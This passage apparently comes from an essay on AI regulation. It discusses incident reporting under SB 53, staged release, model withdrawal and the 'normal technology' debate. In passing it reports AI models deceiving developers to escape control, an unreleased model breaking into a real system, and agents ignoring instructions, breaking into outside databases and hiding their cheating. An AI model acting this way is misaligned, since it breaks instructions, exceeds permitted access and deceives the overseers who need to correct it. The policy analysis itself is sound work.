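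The fourth incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a gap in the filters meant to block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. Compared with these delays, the difference between a 72-hour deadline and a 15-day one is small. Requiring companies to keep complete records and search them regularly might speed up correction more than shortening the deadline would.

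SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe that has begun. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into a stranger's server without hurting anyone might fall outside the definition. Airlines became safer partly because pilots and mechanics reported near-misses, and a law that covers mainly actual harm produces few such reports.

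Auditors could check whether a company keeps the records it says it keeps and follows its own safety plan. They can do this without knowing what the next model will be able to do. But if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, the first audits in Illinois will come too late to affect that development.

Staged release limits the damage from common faults that nobody foresaw, but it is poor at catching rare faults or harms that take years to develop. A company first offers a model to a small group and watches what happens. Suppose it starts with 10,000 people and plans to reach 100 million. A fault that harms one user in 1,000 will harm about ten people in the first stage, and the company can fix it before it harms 100,000. A fault that harms one user in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of harming nobody in the first group,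 and would then harm about 1,000 people after full release.

In 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos-class models in stages, offering them first to a limited set of partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months because of the delay, but that many companies secured their systems in time. The staged release gave other people time to prepare for the model, in addition to revealing faults in it. Anthropic did this voluntarily, and a competitor with a similar model could have decided not to.

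The last resort is to withdraw a model. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. Such powers work best when a model runs only on its developer's computers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone may have a copy and no order can recall every copy.

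A company that can switch off every copy of its model may still be unwilling to do so if hospitals or banks depend on it. The company could test this dependence by withdrawing the model for one planned day. If customers' services kept running, it would have evidence that it could correct a mistake by switching the model off. If they failed, it would learn of the problem at a time it chose.

### AI as a normal technology

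Some scholars think the more drastic of these measures are based on a mistaken view of what AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that it may transform society but expect this to take decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

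They distinguish between AI methods, the products people build with them, and the use of those products. A method can improve overnight, but a hospital must still test a product, train its staff and change its routines. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. An American survey in August 2024 found that 40% of adults used generative AI, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

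Narayanan and Kapoor also think that safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes could do serious harm. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly gave away the diagnosis. After failures like this, institutions become more careful and regulators add rules. For example, after a sudden fall in share prices in 2010 drew attention to automated trading, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

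They therefore recommend *resilience*, the ability of society to absorb failures and recover from them whatever their cause. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. They oppose policies designed for a superintelligence that may never exist. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, restricting it to a few companies would concentrate power and make society depend on a small number of systems. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly concludes from past debates about nuclear power and the environment that new risks usually resemble old ones and require less sweeping measures than the warnings suggest.

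This view fits AI's small effect on output and employment so far. It also fits the human mistake behind Anthropic's four incidents, which an ordinary check of the test equipment might have prevented. But Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. In the January incident, an early version of a model got into a real system while its developer was still testing the model. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against that kind of accident.

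The disagreement is mostly about speed. If important effects take decades, institutions can correct their mistakes, as they did with aircraft. If AI speeds up its own development, the most dangerous abilities may appear inside a few companies before other institutions have time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor say they can't be certain of their predictions. Resilience is useful in both cases, but it may not be enough if AI speeds up its own development.

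In a post for the Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller goes further and argues that fear of runaway machines misunderstands control. He distinguishes three kinds. In the first, a person or machine controls its own actions to achieve a purpose, and a machine's purpose comes from people. In the second, markets, laws and languages coordinate many people without anyone directing them. In the third, public policy tries to change the results of that coordination, which is a very indirect form of control. Mueller thinks AI belongs to the first two kinds and can't escape human purposes, because a machine has no values of its own and people can switch it off.

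On this view, talk of autonomous machines distorts policy by drawing attention away from the people who deploy them and the incentives they face. When an armed drone kills the wrong person, those who programmed and launched it are responsible. This point matters for regulation because a legislator worried about a machine with a will of its own might limit the size of AI models and overlook an employer who uses a small, badly tested one to dismiss staff.

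But Mueller infers too much from AI's lack of values. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also expresses doubt that AI agents have a will of their own, but it describes an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which agents ignored instructions, broke into outside databases and hid their cheating. An agent can do this without being alive or wanting anything, because its training rewarded success. Switching it off also requires someone to notice what it is doing and be willing to lose its services.

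### When regulators are overconfident

Mueller adds that policymakers are limited by imperfect knowledge, self-interest and the institutions they depend on. Studies of officials support at least the point about imperfect knowledge. In Friedman's survey, only 57% of the statements that security officials thought 90% likely were true. Nobody has run a comparable test on AI regulators, but there is no obvious reason they would do much better, and they regulate a field whose progress even specialists have misjudged.

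One prediction behind California's SB 53 already looks doubtful. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the assumption that the most capable models would need at least that many. Kaplan has since disclosed that Anthropic used fewer to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts calculations the same way, those models fall outside the definition, and Anthropic would not have to publish the report that the law requires with each new frontier model. Anthropic still has other duties under the law if it has trained any model above the threshold.

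The legislature allowed for this kind of mistake. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. A wrong threshold does less damage if officials review it every year than if it stays in force for a decade, so regulators can apply Collingridge's advice to their own decisions as well as to the companies'.

Regulators also get lopsided feedback. If they approve a model that causes a disaster, everyone finds out, but if they block one that would have been harmless and useful, nobody sees the lost benefits. Over time they may become too cautious without any evidence of their mistake. Companies face the opposite problem, because they see the sales they lose by waiting more clearly than the accidents they avoid. A regulator could reduce its own error by approving a few models it is unsure about for small, closely watched trials, as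 long as the possible harm is reversible.

Capability limits and approval before release depend most on prediction, because someone must judge how dangerous a model is before many people have used it. Incident reports and audits depend on it much less, because a company can record what its models do, and an auditor can check the records, without knowing which failure to expect. Releasing a model in stages and rehearsing its withdrawal also work against unforeseen faults, but only if the faults show up quickly and people can undo the damage.

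Those conditions don't hold for every harm. Nobody can recall a copied set of weights or a virus that has begun to spread, so correction alone is a poor plan for either. A government can try to prevent such harms by restricting models it predicts will be dangerous, though its predictions will sometimes be wrong. It can also prepare defences that need less foresight, such as a stock of protective equipment, which would be useful in an epidemic whether or not AI was involved.
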